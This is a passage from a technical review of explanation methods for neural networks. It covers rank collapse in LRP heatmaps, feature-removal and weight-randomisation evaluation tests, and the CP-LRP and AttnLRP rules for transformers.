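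In the photographs of zebras and elephants, the contrastive heatmaps highlighted only the animal in question. They also put their strongest relevance inside the object's bounding box more often than ordinary LRP did. In another test, Gu and colleagues covered a 9 by 9 patch around the most relevant pixel with average values and measured how far the class's activation fell:

| Method | AlexNet | VGG-16 |
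|---|---|---|
| Random position | 0.077 | 0.081 |
| LRP (z+ and box rules) | 0.162 | 0.371 |
| Contrastive, other classes | 0.209 | 0.384 |
| Contrastive, reversed weights | 0.203 | 0.391 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.184 | 0.448 |

The improvement on VGG-16 is small. Guided Backpropagation does best on that network even though it failed the weight-randomisation test, so finding one important patch evidently doesn't require a heatmap that depends on the class.

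Subtracting one class's heatmap from the other's doesn't stop the collapse. In the two-neuron example, the heatmaps after five layers are (0.572, 0.428) and (0.570, 0.430), so the contrastive heatmap for class A is about (0.002, 0). This is only about 0.2% of the relevance, but it looks like a clear answer when stretched to the full colour range. If the collapse had reached the limit of the computer's precision, only rounding errors would remain.

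A related remedy changes the last layer instead. Excitation backpropagation, introduced in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016), treats relevance as the probability that a neuron wins a competition, and amounts to the z+ rule. Its contrastive version computes the last dense layer's matrix with the normal weights and again with their signs reversed, then subtracts the second result from the first. According to *Excitation Backprop for RNNs* (2017), this cancels the winners that classes share and amplifies the neurons that distinguish them.

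This puts negative entries into one matrix, and Sixt and colleagues agree that it makes the heatmaps more sensitive to the class. But all the layers below still use non-negative matrices, which shrink the contrast again. Sixt and colleagues expect that with additional dense layers underneath, the heatmaps would again become insensitive to the class.

### Composites restore the class only coarsely

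Kohlbrenner and colleagues used composites, which keep LRP-0 or LRP-ε in the dense layers, and obtained different VGG-16 heatmaps for the cat and the dog, each concentrated on the correct animal.

Most of this difference comes from the dense layers. In one variant, Kohlbrenner and colleagues used the flat rule throughout the convolutional layers, so the weights and activations there did not affect how relevance was shared. The heatmaps still separated the two animals, but only as coarse blobs.

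Sixt and colleagues found the same limit with α = 1 and α = 2 in the convolutional layers. Randomising VGG-16's weights changed the composite heatmaps, but mostly made the same image structure stronger in some places and weaker in others. The dense layers don't collapse, so they can determine how much relevance each position in the last convolutional layer receives. The collapse begins below that layer, and each position's relevance spreads over the pixels in a nearly fixed pattern. *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* compares this to adjusting a fixed heatmap on a coarse grid, such as 8 by 8 cells.

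Suppose an image has a dog on the left and a cat on the right. The composite can brighten the left half when explaining "dog" and the right half when explaining "cat". But if the network recognised the dog by its ears, and another class depended on the texture of its fur, the composite would highlight much the same pixels of the dog for both classes. Measuring how much relevance falls inside a bounding box cannot detect this, because a coarse adjustment is enough to move relevance into the box.

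Composites don't even prevent the global collapse on ResNet-50. The network averages its last convolutional layer over all positions before the final dense layer, so the gradient there is identical at every position. That layer has only 7 by 7 positions, so a few 3 by 3 convolutions are enough to mix relevance across all of them. A composite that produces distinct heatmaps on VGG-16 may therefore fail on a network with a different structure.

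### The CLEVR-XAI dispute

The z+ rule nevertheless did very well on a benchmark where the relevant pixels are known. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) used 10,000 computer-generated images, each showing 3 to 10 simple objects on a grey surface. A network had to answer questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" Only one object matters for such a question, and the program that drew the image records which pixels belong to it.

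They trained a relation network, which compares pairs of positions in the image, and it answered 98.2% of these simple questions correctly. They then measured how much of each heatmap's relevance fell on the object in question. Their best LRP setting used the z+ rule in every hidden layer and the box rule at the input:

| Method | Share of relevance on the object |
|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 |
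| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 |
| Gradient × input | 0.43 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 |

The researchers chose each method's settings on the same benchmark they used to score the methods, so the scores are somewhat optimistic. The choice of settings mattered most for integrated gradients, which scored only 0.27 with an all-black reference. For LRP, using LRP-ε in the last three layers gave equal or slightly worse results.

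Arras and colleagues saw this as evidence against the importance of rank collapse. They could not confirm any harm in their own 12-layer network, so they suggested that rank collapse might dominate only in networks with very many layers. However, it had already appeared in a network with six layers. They also argued that an ordinary image classifier should be expected to produce similar heatmaps for different classes, because its hidden layers detect the same features whichever class is explained. These shared features may explain some of the similarity, but not heatmaps that stay the same when the upper layers' weights are randomized.

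Sixt and Landgraf repeated the experiment for *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*. They trained a relation network to 93.47% accuracy, close to the original's 93.3% on the full range of questions, and compared 1,000 z+ heatmaps. Explaining a wrong answer of the same type, such as "sphere" instead of "cube", did not visibly change the heatmaps, but asking a different question about the same image made them highlight other regions.

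The difference comes from where the question enters the network. The relation network attaches an encoding of the question to every pair of image positions before its dense layers process the pairs. Training aligns this encoding with the image features, so positions that match the question produce stronger activations. The z+ rule computes its fractions from those activations, so the fixed pattern left after the collapse highlights the right object. But the network chooses the answer in the last layer, whose influence the collapse removes.

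The benchmark therefore tests whether a heatmap finds the object that the question is about, which z+ heatmaps do well, but not whether the heatmap explains the answer. Sixt and Landgraf point out that if someone altered the last layer so that the network answered "sphere" for every cube, the z+ heatmap would not reflect the change.

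## Scoring heatmaps by removing features, and the dispute with weight randomisation

For most photographs, nobody knows which pixels a network used. Researchers therefore often test a heatmap by removing the features with the highest relevance and measuring how far the network's score falls. LRP does well on this test, but several of its rules do badly on another, which checks whether the heatmap changes when researchers randomise the network's weights.

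### Removing regions in order of relevance

Bach and colleagues inverted the pixels of black-and-white digits one at a time, a procedure now known as pixel flipping. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended it to colour photographs. Their version, region perturbation, has four steps:

1. Divide the image into small regions and rank them by relevance.
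2. Replace all pixels in the most relevant region with random values.
3. Run the network on the altered image and record the score of the explained class.
4. Repeat with the next region, keeping the earlier replacements, until L regions are gone.

Write f(x⁽ᵏ⁾) for the score after k replacements. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) is the average drop,

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · Σ_k [f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)], with k running from 0 to L,

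which the researchers then average over all test images. A larger AOPC is better.

Suppose the original score is 10. Removing three regions one at a time in heatmap A's order lowers the score to 6, 3 and then 1, while heatmap B's order lowers it to 9, 8 and then 7. Including the zero drop before any removal, the drops from the original score are 0, 4, 7 and 9 for A and 0, 1, 2 and 3 for B. The AOPC is the average of these drops, which is 20/4 = 5 for A and 6/4 = 1.5 for B.

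Removal can also start with the least relevant region. A good heatmap then keeps the score high for as long as possible.

AOPC depends only on the order in which a heatmap ranks the features. In the example network, setting x2 to zero and then x1 gives an output of 0 both times, so the AOPC is 3.33. Setting x1 to zero first gives outputs of 2 and then 0, so the AOPC is 2.67. LRP-0 assigned relevances of 0 to x1 and 5 to x2, and LRP-αβ with α = 2 assigned 3.33 and 11.67. Both rank x2 first, so both get an AOPC of 3.33, even though the LRP-αβ relevances add up to three times the output.

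Samek and colleagues used 5,040 images from each of three collections, ILSVRC2012 (part of ImageNet) and the scene collections SUN397 and MIT Places. In each image, they replaced 100 regions of 9 by 9 pixels, or 15.7% of its area, with random values, and repeated this ten times with different values. They compared LRP with sensitivity maps, which show the size of the gradient at each pixel, and with deconvolution, which passes a signal back through the network's filters and drops negative values at each ReLU.

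LRP had the highest AOPC on all three datasets, followed by deconvolution. LRP-ε did slightly better than LRP-αβ. On SUN397, the sensitivity maps did worse than a random order. Samek and colleagues attribute this to the classifier having been trained on MIT Places, which made its gradient less reliable on photographs from other datasets.

They also compared the heatmaps' file sizes, since a less noisy map compresses better. The average sizes in kilobytes, for PNG and then JPEG, were as follows.

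| Images | Sensitivity | Deconvolution | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUN397 | 183, 25 | 166, 20 | 154, 14 |
| ILSVRC2012 | 177, 22 | 164, 18 | 154, 13 |
| MIT Places | 183, 25 | 167, 20 | 155, 14 |

A small file size is weak evidence of a good heatmap, because a blank one would compress best. AOPC is more informative, but it also depends on the model. As Samek and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, its AOPC rose with its accuracy, so two explanation methods need to be compared on the same network.

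Several of these researchers had also developed LRP. They argue that the test doesn't use conservation and so doesn't favour their method, and they used the settings from the original LRP paper without tuning them.

### Damaged images

Replacing a square of an image with random pixels makes the image unlike those in the training data. The score may then fall because the network has lost evidence or because the image is unfamiliar. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics (2022)* included a random order of pixels in a comparison of explanation methods and concluded that both effects lower the score.

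In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how much accuracy a network loses simply because its images are damaged. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new ResNet-50 trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the information needed to recognise the objects was still there.

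Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". They compute a heatmap for every training and test image, replace the pixels it marks as most relevant, and train a new network from scratch on the altered images. The further the new network's accuracy falls, the better the heatmaps are judged to be. They trained five networks for each setting to allow for random variation.

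They first tested the idea on artificial data with 16 features, of which only 4 were informative. They removed the 12 uninformative features first, the worst possible order. Without retraining, accuracy still fell quickly, which made this useless ranking look good, but with retraining it didn't fall until all 12 were gone.

On three photo datasets, the plain gradient, integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than ranking pixels at random. Two methods that combine the gradients of 15 noisy copies of the image, by averaging their squares or taking their variance, did much better. Hooker and colleagues did not test LRP or DeepLIFT. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) later ran ROAR on CIFAR-10 with DeepSHAP, and accuracy did not drop until 70% of the pixels were removed.

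The original network may still have used the pixels that DeepSHAP highlighted, despite this result. If two features carry the same information and a network uses only one of them, a correct heatmap highlights that one. Once it is removed, a new network can learn to use the other and be just as accurate. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that ROAR may show no drop in accuracy until all the redundant features are gone.

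ROAR also favours smooth heatmaps. Song, Cha and Seo (2023) show this in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* by blurring heatmaps before scoring them. Blurring does not use the network, so it cannot add information about the network. Yet in the 2026 version of their paper, blurring improved the result in 76 of 81 comparisons under ROAR and in 78 of 81 under ROAD, a variant from *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*.

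The likely reason is that a blurred heatmap removes solid patches instead of scattered pixels, and a network can partly fill in scattered gaps from the neighbouring pixels. Removing a random half of the pixels from photographs of birds left the retrained network with 71% accuracy, while removing a random rectangle of the same area left it with 28%, even though neither method used the network to choose pixels.

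Song and colleagues also prove that a heatmap can get a better ROAR score after losing all its information about the network. In one example, the data have two random binary features and a label that always equals the first. Some networks rely on the first feature and others on the second, and a correct heatmap shows which. If every heatmap is replaced with one that always ranks the first feature higher, the heatmaps no longer depend on the network. But ROAR then always removes the feature that determines the label, so the retrained network can do no better than chance.

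Filling the gaps more realistically takes less computation than retraining. In their 2020 review, Samek and colleagues used inpainting, which continues the surrounding image into the gap. On VGG-16 and ResNet-50, integrated gradients made the score fall fastest at first, but then its curve levelled off. They link this to adversarial examples, small changes that mislead a network without removing the object, and note that LRP did not have this problem. A steep initial drop can therefore come from removing pixels that easily disrupt the network rather than from removing the evidence it used.

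### How the fill-in changes the ranking

The replacement value matters even in the example network. Removing x2 first gave the higher AOPC when the replacement was zero. If the replacement is 1 instead, removing x2 changes nothing because x2 is already 1, while removing x1 lowers the output from 5 to 4. The AOPC is then 0.67 for removing x1 first and 0.33 for removing x2 first, so the heatmap that ranks x1 higher scores better. DeepLIFT's scores depend on its reference in the same way.

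Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, measured the effect on real classifiers. They combined five ways of filling gaps, four numbers of regions and two versions of ResNet-50 into 40 set-ups, and tested each on 100 ImageNet images. Removing the most relevant regions first produced 17 different rankings of the explanation methods, and removing the least relevant first produced 23. For three of the methods, two of the fill-ins gave these rankings, from best to worst:

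| Fill-in | Most relevant first | Least relevant first |
|---|---|---|
| Content from other training images | Integrated gradients, LRP, gradient | LRP, gradient, integrated gradients |
| Inpainting by a diffusion model | LRP, gradient, integrated gradients | Integrated gradients, LRP, gradient |

Someone who wanted to promote integrated gradients or LRP could therefore pick a set-up in which it came first.

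To find the cause, Blücher and colleagues removed regions in random order and averaged the scores along the way. A high average means that the network still recognises the damaged image. The average was highest when the diffusion model filled the gaps with realistic generated content. It was low when pieces of other training images filled them, because these look natural but conflict with the rest of the picture. The choice of fill-in affected the average more than the network or the number and shape of the regions did.

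The average also limits what each test can measure. If random removal already destroys the score, removing the most relevant regions first can hardly do better. If random removal barely lowers the score, removing the least relevant first has little room to show an advantage. Blücher and colleagues therefore subtract one curve from the other:

SRG = (average score, least relevant first) − (average score, most relevant first).

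For a random heatmap, the two averages are equal, so the symmetric relevance gain is zero. Using this measure reduced the number of different rankings to 7, and these differed only in the order of neighbouring, low-ranked methods. Lee and colleagues used the same kind of gap between two curves to test DynamicLRP.

With 25 regions and a simple inpainting method, LRP was the most faithful of the fast methods tested, scoring 0.35 against 0.25 for the size of the gradient, 0.23 for integrated gradients and 0.05 for gradient × input. Shapley values, estimated by covering many combinations of regions, reached 0.47 but took far more computation. Consistent rankings can still share a bias. All 40 set-ups explained the class the network had predicted, so none of them tested whether a heatmap changes for another class.

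### Why occlusion and weight randomisation disagree

The weight-randomisation test ranks attribution methods in nearly the opposite order to the removal test. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) ran both tests on ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0 with 1,000 ImageNet images. For the removal test, they replaced the 30 most relevant regions with patches from a blurred copy of the image. Guided Backpropagation and several variants of LRP clearly beat the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients on this test, but the gradient methods did better under weight randomisation.

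Binder, Montavon, Müller and Samek also co-wrote the paper that introduced LRP, so they had an interest in the outcome. They give several reasons to distrust the ranking from weight randomisation, and those reasons don't depend on that interest.

One is that noise improves a method's result. The test usually compares the heatmaps before and after randomisation with the similarity index SSIM, and a lower value counts as better. If the two heatmaps have the same average and the small constants in the formula are negligible, SSIM is approximately

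2·cov(A, B) / (var(A) + var(B)).

Suppose a method draws the same outline of a bird whatever the weights, and the outline has a variance of 1. The heatmaps before and after randomisation are identical, so SSIM is 1 and the method fails the test. If we add independent random noise with a variance of 3 to each heatmap, the covariance is still 1 but each variance is 4, so SSIM falls to 2/8 = 0.25. The method now scores much better, even though the outline still doesn't depend on the weights. Binder and colleagues prove that, among heatmaps with non-negative covariance, uncorrelated ones get the lowest expected SSIM. They obtain similar results for rank correlation and mean squared error, so switching to those measures doesn't solve the problem.

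This matters for gradients because shattering makes them resemble noise in deep networks. But unlike random noise, the gradient is computed exactly from the weights, so its large change after randomisation is partly a correct response to a different network.

Another reason is that randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the network is g(φ(x)), where φ is the trained lower layers and g the randomised upper ones, a pixel that doesn't affect φ(x) can't affect the output, whatever g is. A faithful heatmap should therefore give that pixel no relevance before or after randomisation. Binder and colleagues illustrate this with a VGG-16 in which they randomised everything above layer 12. Across five sets of random weights, grass and the surface of a lake stayed irrelevant, while the outline of a fish and the features of a face stayed prominent.

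Strong activations also tend to remain influential. Suppose a neuron has two groups of inputs of equal size, one at least ten times as active as the other, and its weights come from a normal distribution centred on zero. When the strong group's total contribution is positive, the weak group has at most about a 3% chance of contributing as much or more. Regions that strongly activate the last trained layer are therefore likely to keep their high relevance.

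Skip connections also help keep heatmaps similar after randomisation. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single layer of a ResNet-34, the 1,000 class logits stayed clearly correlated with the originals, because most of the signal bypassed that layer. The LRP heatmap hardly changed either. The relevance that passed through the randomised layer changed a lot, but it was small compared with the relevance through the skip connection. A faithful explanation should stay similar when the output does. This argument applies best to randomising one layer at a time, because the cascading test randomises the final layer first and so doesn't preserve the original logits.

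Binder and colleagues conclude that the weight randomisation test should only show whether a heatmap responds to the weights at all. They advise against using the amount of change to rank methods that pass. They also concede that removing features is an imperfect test, because it produces implausible images and its results depend on how the features are altered.

### The objections do not refute rank collapse

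Neither the proof of rank collapse by Sixt and colleagues nor their direct measurement involves random weights or SSIM. For the measurement, they varied only the relevance at an upper layer of a trained network.

In one trained network, the z+ heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles Spaniel" are almost identical. Noise can explain why gradient heatmaps do well under weight randomisation, but it doesn't explain this similarity. Features that stay irrelevant explain why the background remains dark in both heatmaps, but the pattern within the animals is also the same, which they don't explain. The VGG-16 demonstration by Binder and colleagues used a composite of LRP-0 in the dense layers and LRP-γ in the layers below, so it provides little evidence about using the z+ rule throughout.

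A collapsed heatmap can still score well on feature-removal tests. Suppose a photograph shows a large dog and a small cat, and the heatmaps for both classes rank the dog's pixels first. If the network predicts "dog", removing those pixels lowers the score quickly and the AOPC is high. The same order would do badly for "cat", but a benchmark that explains only the predicted class doesn't test this. The results from the two tests are therefore compatible. The z+ rule can find pixels that matter for the prediction without showing how the upper layers chose between classes.

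Removing features can reveal this fault if the test compares classes, as Shrikumar and colleagues did when they erased pixels to turn one digit into another. If a heatmap is the same for both classes, its ranking of the pixels doesn't help in choosing which ones to erase.

### Revised randomisation tests

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to repair the randomisation test. Two of the four authors had also worked on the critique by Binder and colleagues. Their first revision reduces noise by averaging each heatmap over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing heatmaps. They also randomised the layers from the bottom up, so that trained lower layers would not keep feeding the same features to random layers above.

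As expected, averaging made the gradient methods look worse and barely affected the z+ rule or Guided Backpropagation. But the largest difference in SSIM between methods fell only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. If averaging removed most of the noise, noise accounts for only about a tenth of the gap.

The other revision avoids comparing heatmaps pixel by pixel. It sorts the relevance values of a heatmap into bins and computes the entropy of the resulting histogram, which is higher when the values are spread more evenly over the bins. It then randomises the whole network and measures the relative increase:

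(entropy after − entropy before) / entropy before.

An explanation of a random network should contain less structure, so this version of the weight randomisation test measures the relative rise in the explanation's entropy. A rise from 2.0 to 2.5 gives a score of 0.25. The test ranked Guided Backpropagation above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, the reverse of what Adebayo and colleagues had found. No method was consistently best across the four combinations of network and dataset, and in some of them LRP-ε, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad ranked slightly below randomly generated heatmaps.

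Hedström and colleagues then measured the reliability of the original and revised tests. A reliable test should give stable results after a slight disturbance to the images or weights, and different results after a severe one. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the tests scored between 0.52 and 0.74 in 16 comparisons. The original never scored highest, but the gap was often within the variation between runs.

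Every method's explanations changed to some degree when the network was randomised, so Hedström and colleagues count all the methods as sensitive to the weights. The z+ rule could still suffer from rank collapse, because randomising the whole network also changes the lower layers, and the rule depends on their weights and activations. Its heatmaps would change even if the upper layers had no influence on them. Bottom-up randomisation has the same limitation, because by the time it reaches the upper layers it has already changed all the layers below. Top-down randomisation is harder to interpret, but it isolates the layers that rank collapse makes irrelevant. The entropy version also can't detect relevance values moving to different pixels, because this leaves the histogram unchanged.

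Researchers still use the top-down test but rely less on its ranking. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), which explains networks by writing them as a difference of two convex functions, randomises the last three dense layers of VGG-16 as a complementary check and cites the test's known shortcomings. Heatmaps from its method, SplitLRP, changed less under randomisation when the network was split at a deeper layer. The paper attributes this to the method itself, in which changes to the final weights have little effect on the relevance.

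*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) compares the backward calculations instead of the heatmaps. It treats relevance as flowing along many paths from the output to the input, and describes the gradient and LRP-αβ by how each distributes weight over these paths. It then measures the distance between the trained and randomised networks' distributions. This distance differentiated the two networks even when their heatmaps looked alike.

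Changing a network's weights can change the paths through which a method assigns relevance without changing the heatmap, because many different sets of paths can add up to the same relevance for each pixel. Researchers who study the paths can detect the change, but someone who sees only the heatmap cannot tell the networks apart.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution*, the survey from July 2026, treats randomisation checks as necessary but not sufficient. It recommends randomising the weights and, as a separate check, training the network on shuffled labels. Both should change the heatmaps. It warns that a method can pass both checks and still be uninformative for the task.

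## Rules for attention, softmax and normalisation in transformers

Transformers, the networks behind current language models and many image classifiers, contain operations that the rules described so far don't cover. The two main sets of LRP rules for transformers are CP-LRP and AttnLRP, which differ mostly in whether attention weights receive relevance.

### Attention heads and layer normalisation

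A transformer divides a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) or an image into patches, and represents each one by a vector, a list of numbers that every layer updates. Attention heads combine information from different tokens. A head multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The matching score s_ji is the product of token j's query and token i's key, divided by a constant. The softmax turns these scores into attention weights, which are positive and sum to 1, and the head's output is the weighted average of the values:

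A_ji = exp(s_ji) / Σ_m exp(s_jm)

o_j = Σ_i A_ji·v_i.

Suppose an attention head has two tokens with scalar values 4 and 8 and attention scores 1.10 and 0. The exponentials of the scores are about 3 and 1, so the attention weights are about 0.75 and 0.25. The output is about 0.75·4 + 0.25·8 = 3 + 2 = 5.

Layer normalisation keeps the vectors at a steady scale. It subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation:

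y_i = (x_i − mean) / √(variance + δ),

where δ is a tiny constant. For example, (1, 2, 6) becomes (−0.93, −0.46, 1.39). A learned scale and shift usually follow. Many language models use RMSNorm, a variant that leaves out the mean.

### Where the older rules fail

LRP-0 and its relatives assume that a neuron multiplies activations by fixed weights. In an attention head, both the attention weights and the values depend on the input. Applying LRP-0 twice, first with the attention weights treated as fixed and then with the values treated as fixed, counts the relevance twice. If the output has a relevance of 5, the values and the attention weights each receive 5, for a total of 10. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) proves that this doubling happens in any such matrix product.

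The softmax causes a different problem, because every attention weight depends on all the matching scores. It also has a nonzero output when all its inputs are zero. With N tokens, each attention weight is then 1/N, and no input accounts for it.

Normalisation nearly eliminates the total relevance under gradient × input. The sum of gradient × input over all inputs measures how fast the output changes when every input grows by the same factor. Doubling (1, 2, 6) to (2, 4, 12) leaves the normalised vector unchanged, so that sum is close to zero. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, derive the exact fraction of relevance that remains after this step:

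Σ_i R(x_i) = (1 − variance / (variance + δ)) · Σ_i R(y_i).

With a variance of 1 and δ = 0.000001, about a millionth of the relevance remains. The individual relevances can be larger, but they almost cancel out. Explaining the third output above, 1.39, gives the three inputs relevances of 0.04, −0.11 and 0.07.

Ding and colleagues applied LRP to attention in a translation model in 2017. Voita and colleagues later adapted it to transformers, and in 2021 Chefer and colleagues combined LRP with the gradients of the attention weights. According to Achtibat and colleagues, these early methods either passed relevance through the softmax unchanged or took the part that no input accounts for and divided it equally among the inputs.

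Both approaches can assign relevance to a matching score of zero, such as the second score in the example. In the next step down, LRP-ε then divides that relevance by zero plus a tiny ε. When Achtibat and colleagues tried both approaches on LLaMA 2, a language model from Meta, relevances reached about 10¹⁵, and the heatmaps looked like random noise. With CP-LRP and AttnLRP, relevances stayed between −4 and 4. Chefer and colleagues found that their method became more faithful in some attention layers when they removed the LRP part.

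### CP-LRP: treating the attention weights as constants

Ali and colleagues started from gradient × input and checked which parts of a transformer fail to conserve relevance. Besides normalisation, they identified the attention head. If the scores and token vectors both average to zero under the attention weights, the totals satisfy

Σ_i R(x_i) + Σ_j R(x′_j) = Σ_j R(y_j) + 2·Σ_j Cov_j(s, x)·∂f/∂y_j.

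Here x are the tokens that supply keys and values, x′ are the tokens that supply queries, and y are the head's outputs. The last term contains the covariance between the matching scores and the token vectors. The head computes the scores from those vectors, so this term is unlikely to be zero, and an explanation can give some heads too much relevance and others too little.

Their solution, CP-LRP (conservative propagation), treats the attention weights as constants during the backward pass, so the queries and keys receive no relevance. The head then becomes an ordinary linear layer, and LRP-0 divides the relevance among the values. In the example, the tokens receive 3 and 2.

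CP-LRP also treats the standard deviation in layer normalisation as a constant, which leaves only the subtraction of the mean, a linear operation. The inputs now receive relevances of −0.15, −0.31 and 1.85, which sum to the output of 1.39.

Programmers can implement these rules by marking the attention weights and standard deviations as constants in the code and then computing gradient × input, which takes no longer than usual. The original version of CP-LRP used the ordinary gradient at the activation functions of the feed-forward layers. Later implementations apply LRP there too, so results labelled CP-LRP are not always comparable.

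Ali and colleagues tested the method on nine datasets of texts, digits and molecules. In one test, they started with an empty input, added tokens or graph nodes in order of relevance, and measured the area under the curve of the correct class's probability. Higher is better:

| Treated as constant | IMDB film reviews | SST-2 film reviews | Emotions in tweets | BACE molecules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
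| Nothing (gradient × input) | 0.920 | 0.847 | 0.652 | 0.646 |
| Attention weights | 0.911 | 0.855 | 0.675 | 0.645 |
| Standard deviation | 0.935 | 0.907 | 0.735 | 0.702 |
| Both | 0.939 | 0.908 | 0.750 | 0.707 |

Using both rules gave the best result on all nine datasets, but most of the gain came from the normalisation rule. Treating only the attention weights as constants slightly lowered the score on IMDB and BACE.

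Using both rules also improved conservation. The relevances added up to the model's output, apart from small differences probably due to biases. Under gradient × input, the sums for a digit classifier were almost anticorrelated with its outputs.

Ali and colleagues also used CP-LRP to look for gender bias in DistilBERT, a small language model, trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They explained the difference between the two class scores and ranked people's names in the reviews by relevance. They found no consistent difference between male and female names. The names that pushed the prediction most strongly towards positive included common Western male names such as "Lee" and "Barry", while those that pushed it most towards negative included "Chan" and "Castro".

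### AttnLRP: sending relevance through the softmax

CP-LRP explains which values an attention head combined, but not why those values received their attention weights. Achtibat and colleagues designed AttnLRP to explain both. It uses LRP-ε for linear layers, passes relevance unchanged through activation functions, and adds rules for the other operations.

When a network multiplies two activations, each receives half of the product's relevance. If either factor were zero, the product would be zero, so their Shapley values relative to zero are equal. In an attention head, the weight A_ji therefore receives

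R(A_ji) = Σ_p A_ji·V_ip / (2·O_jp) · R(O_jp),

where p runs over the entries of the value vector, and V and O hold the values and outputs. The values receive the other half. In the example, the contributions to the output are 3 and 2, so the attention weights receive 1.5 and 1, and so do the values.

For the softmax, AttnLRP uses a first-order Taylor expansion at the actual input. This gives each matching score

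R(s_i) = s_i · (R(A_i) − A_i·Σ_m R(A_m)).

The attention weights in the example have a total relevance of 2.5. The first matching score receives 1.10·(1.5 − 0.75·2.5) = −0.41, and the second receives 0 because that score is zero. The negative sign makes sense because a higher first score would shift attention from the value of 8 to the value of 4 and lower the output. The first token therefore supports the output through its value but opposes it through its match with the query, which CP-LRP can't show.

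Of the 2.5, −0.41 reaches the scores and the remaining 2.91 goes to a bias term, which represents the part of the softmax's output that the linear approximation doesn't attribute to any input. Achtibat and colleagues count this relevance as preserved, just as LRP assigns relevance to ordinary biases. But it never reaches the tokens, so the heatmap doesn't sum to the model's score. The matching score is a sum of products of query and key entries, so its relevance is again split equally between the two.

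AttnLRP uses the same normalisation rule as CP-LRP but derives it from a Taylor expansion at zero, so the expansion point differs between operations. Achtibat and colleagues reject the actual input as the expansion point for normalisation because the rule would then lose almost all relevance. The theory does not determine which point to use, so the case for AttnLRP rests mainly on its test results.

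LRP-ε produces noisy heatmaps for vision transformers, which Achtibat and colleagues attribute to shattered gradients. They therefore use LRP-γ in the convolutional layer (γ = 0.25) and in the linear layers outside the attention heads (γ = 0.05). They saw no such noise in language models and suspect that the discrete nature of text makes those models more robust.

### Tests of AttnLRP on language and vision models

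Achtibat and colleagues compared the methods on four models: a vision transformer (ViT-B-16), the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 2, Flan-T5-XL, and Mixtral 8x7b, which sends each token to a few of its eight expert sub-networks. For the vision transformer and LLaMA 2, they used the gap between the curves for removing the least and the most relevant features first. The tasks were to classify images, classify film reviews, and predict the next word of Wikipedia articles. For the other two models, they measured how often the most relevant token lay inside the correct answer to a question about a text. Higher is better in every column:

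| Method | ViT, images | LLaMA 2, reviews | LLaMA 2, Wikipedia | Mixtral, answers | Flan-T5, answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| CP-LRP with LRP-ε | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| CP-LRP with LRP-γ | 6.06 | – | – | – | – |
| Gradient-weighted attention rollout | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
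| Gradient × input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.60 |

Attention rollout multiplies the attention weights of successive layers together, and this version also weights them by their gradients.

On the vision transformer, nearly all of the improvement over the original CP-LRP comes from LRP-γ. When both methods use it, they score 6.19 and 6.06. The results for two larger vision transformers are similar, at 7.17 against 6.97 and 6.06 against 5.99.

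On Mixtral, the large gain comes only partly from attention. The feed-forward layers of LLaMA 2 and Mixtral also multiply two activations, one of which acts as a gate, and Mixtral uses a softmax to weight its experts. The original CP-LRP had no rules for these layers, so Achtibat and colleagues extended it by treating the gates and expert weights as constants. They then replaced the CP-LRP rules with AttnLRP rules one type of layer at a time:

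| AttnLRP rules in | LLaMA 2, reviews | LLaMA 2, Wikipedia | Mixtral, answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No layers (CP-LRP) | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 |
| Attention | 2.09 | 9.49 | 0.70 |
| Attention and gates | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.78 |
| Attention, gates and expert weights | – | – | 0.96 |

More than half of Mixtral's gain came from outside the attention heads. The gain is therefore good evidence for the AttnLRP rules as a set, but weaker evidence that sending relevance through the attention softmax is the main reason for it.

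The question-answering test also assumes that the answer's tokens should be the most relevant. For example, when asked in which country Normandy is located, Mixtral answered "France". AttnLRP gave the most relevance to "France" in the text, and CP-LRP gave it to "Normandy". Under this test, CP-LRP's heatmap is wrong, although the model could hardly have answered without finding "Normandy". Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption isn't entirely accurate. On Mixtral, AttnLRP's positive relevance also overlapped less with the answer (0.72) than that of AtMan (0.83), a method that suppresses the attention to one token at a time.

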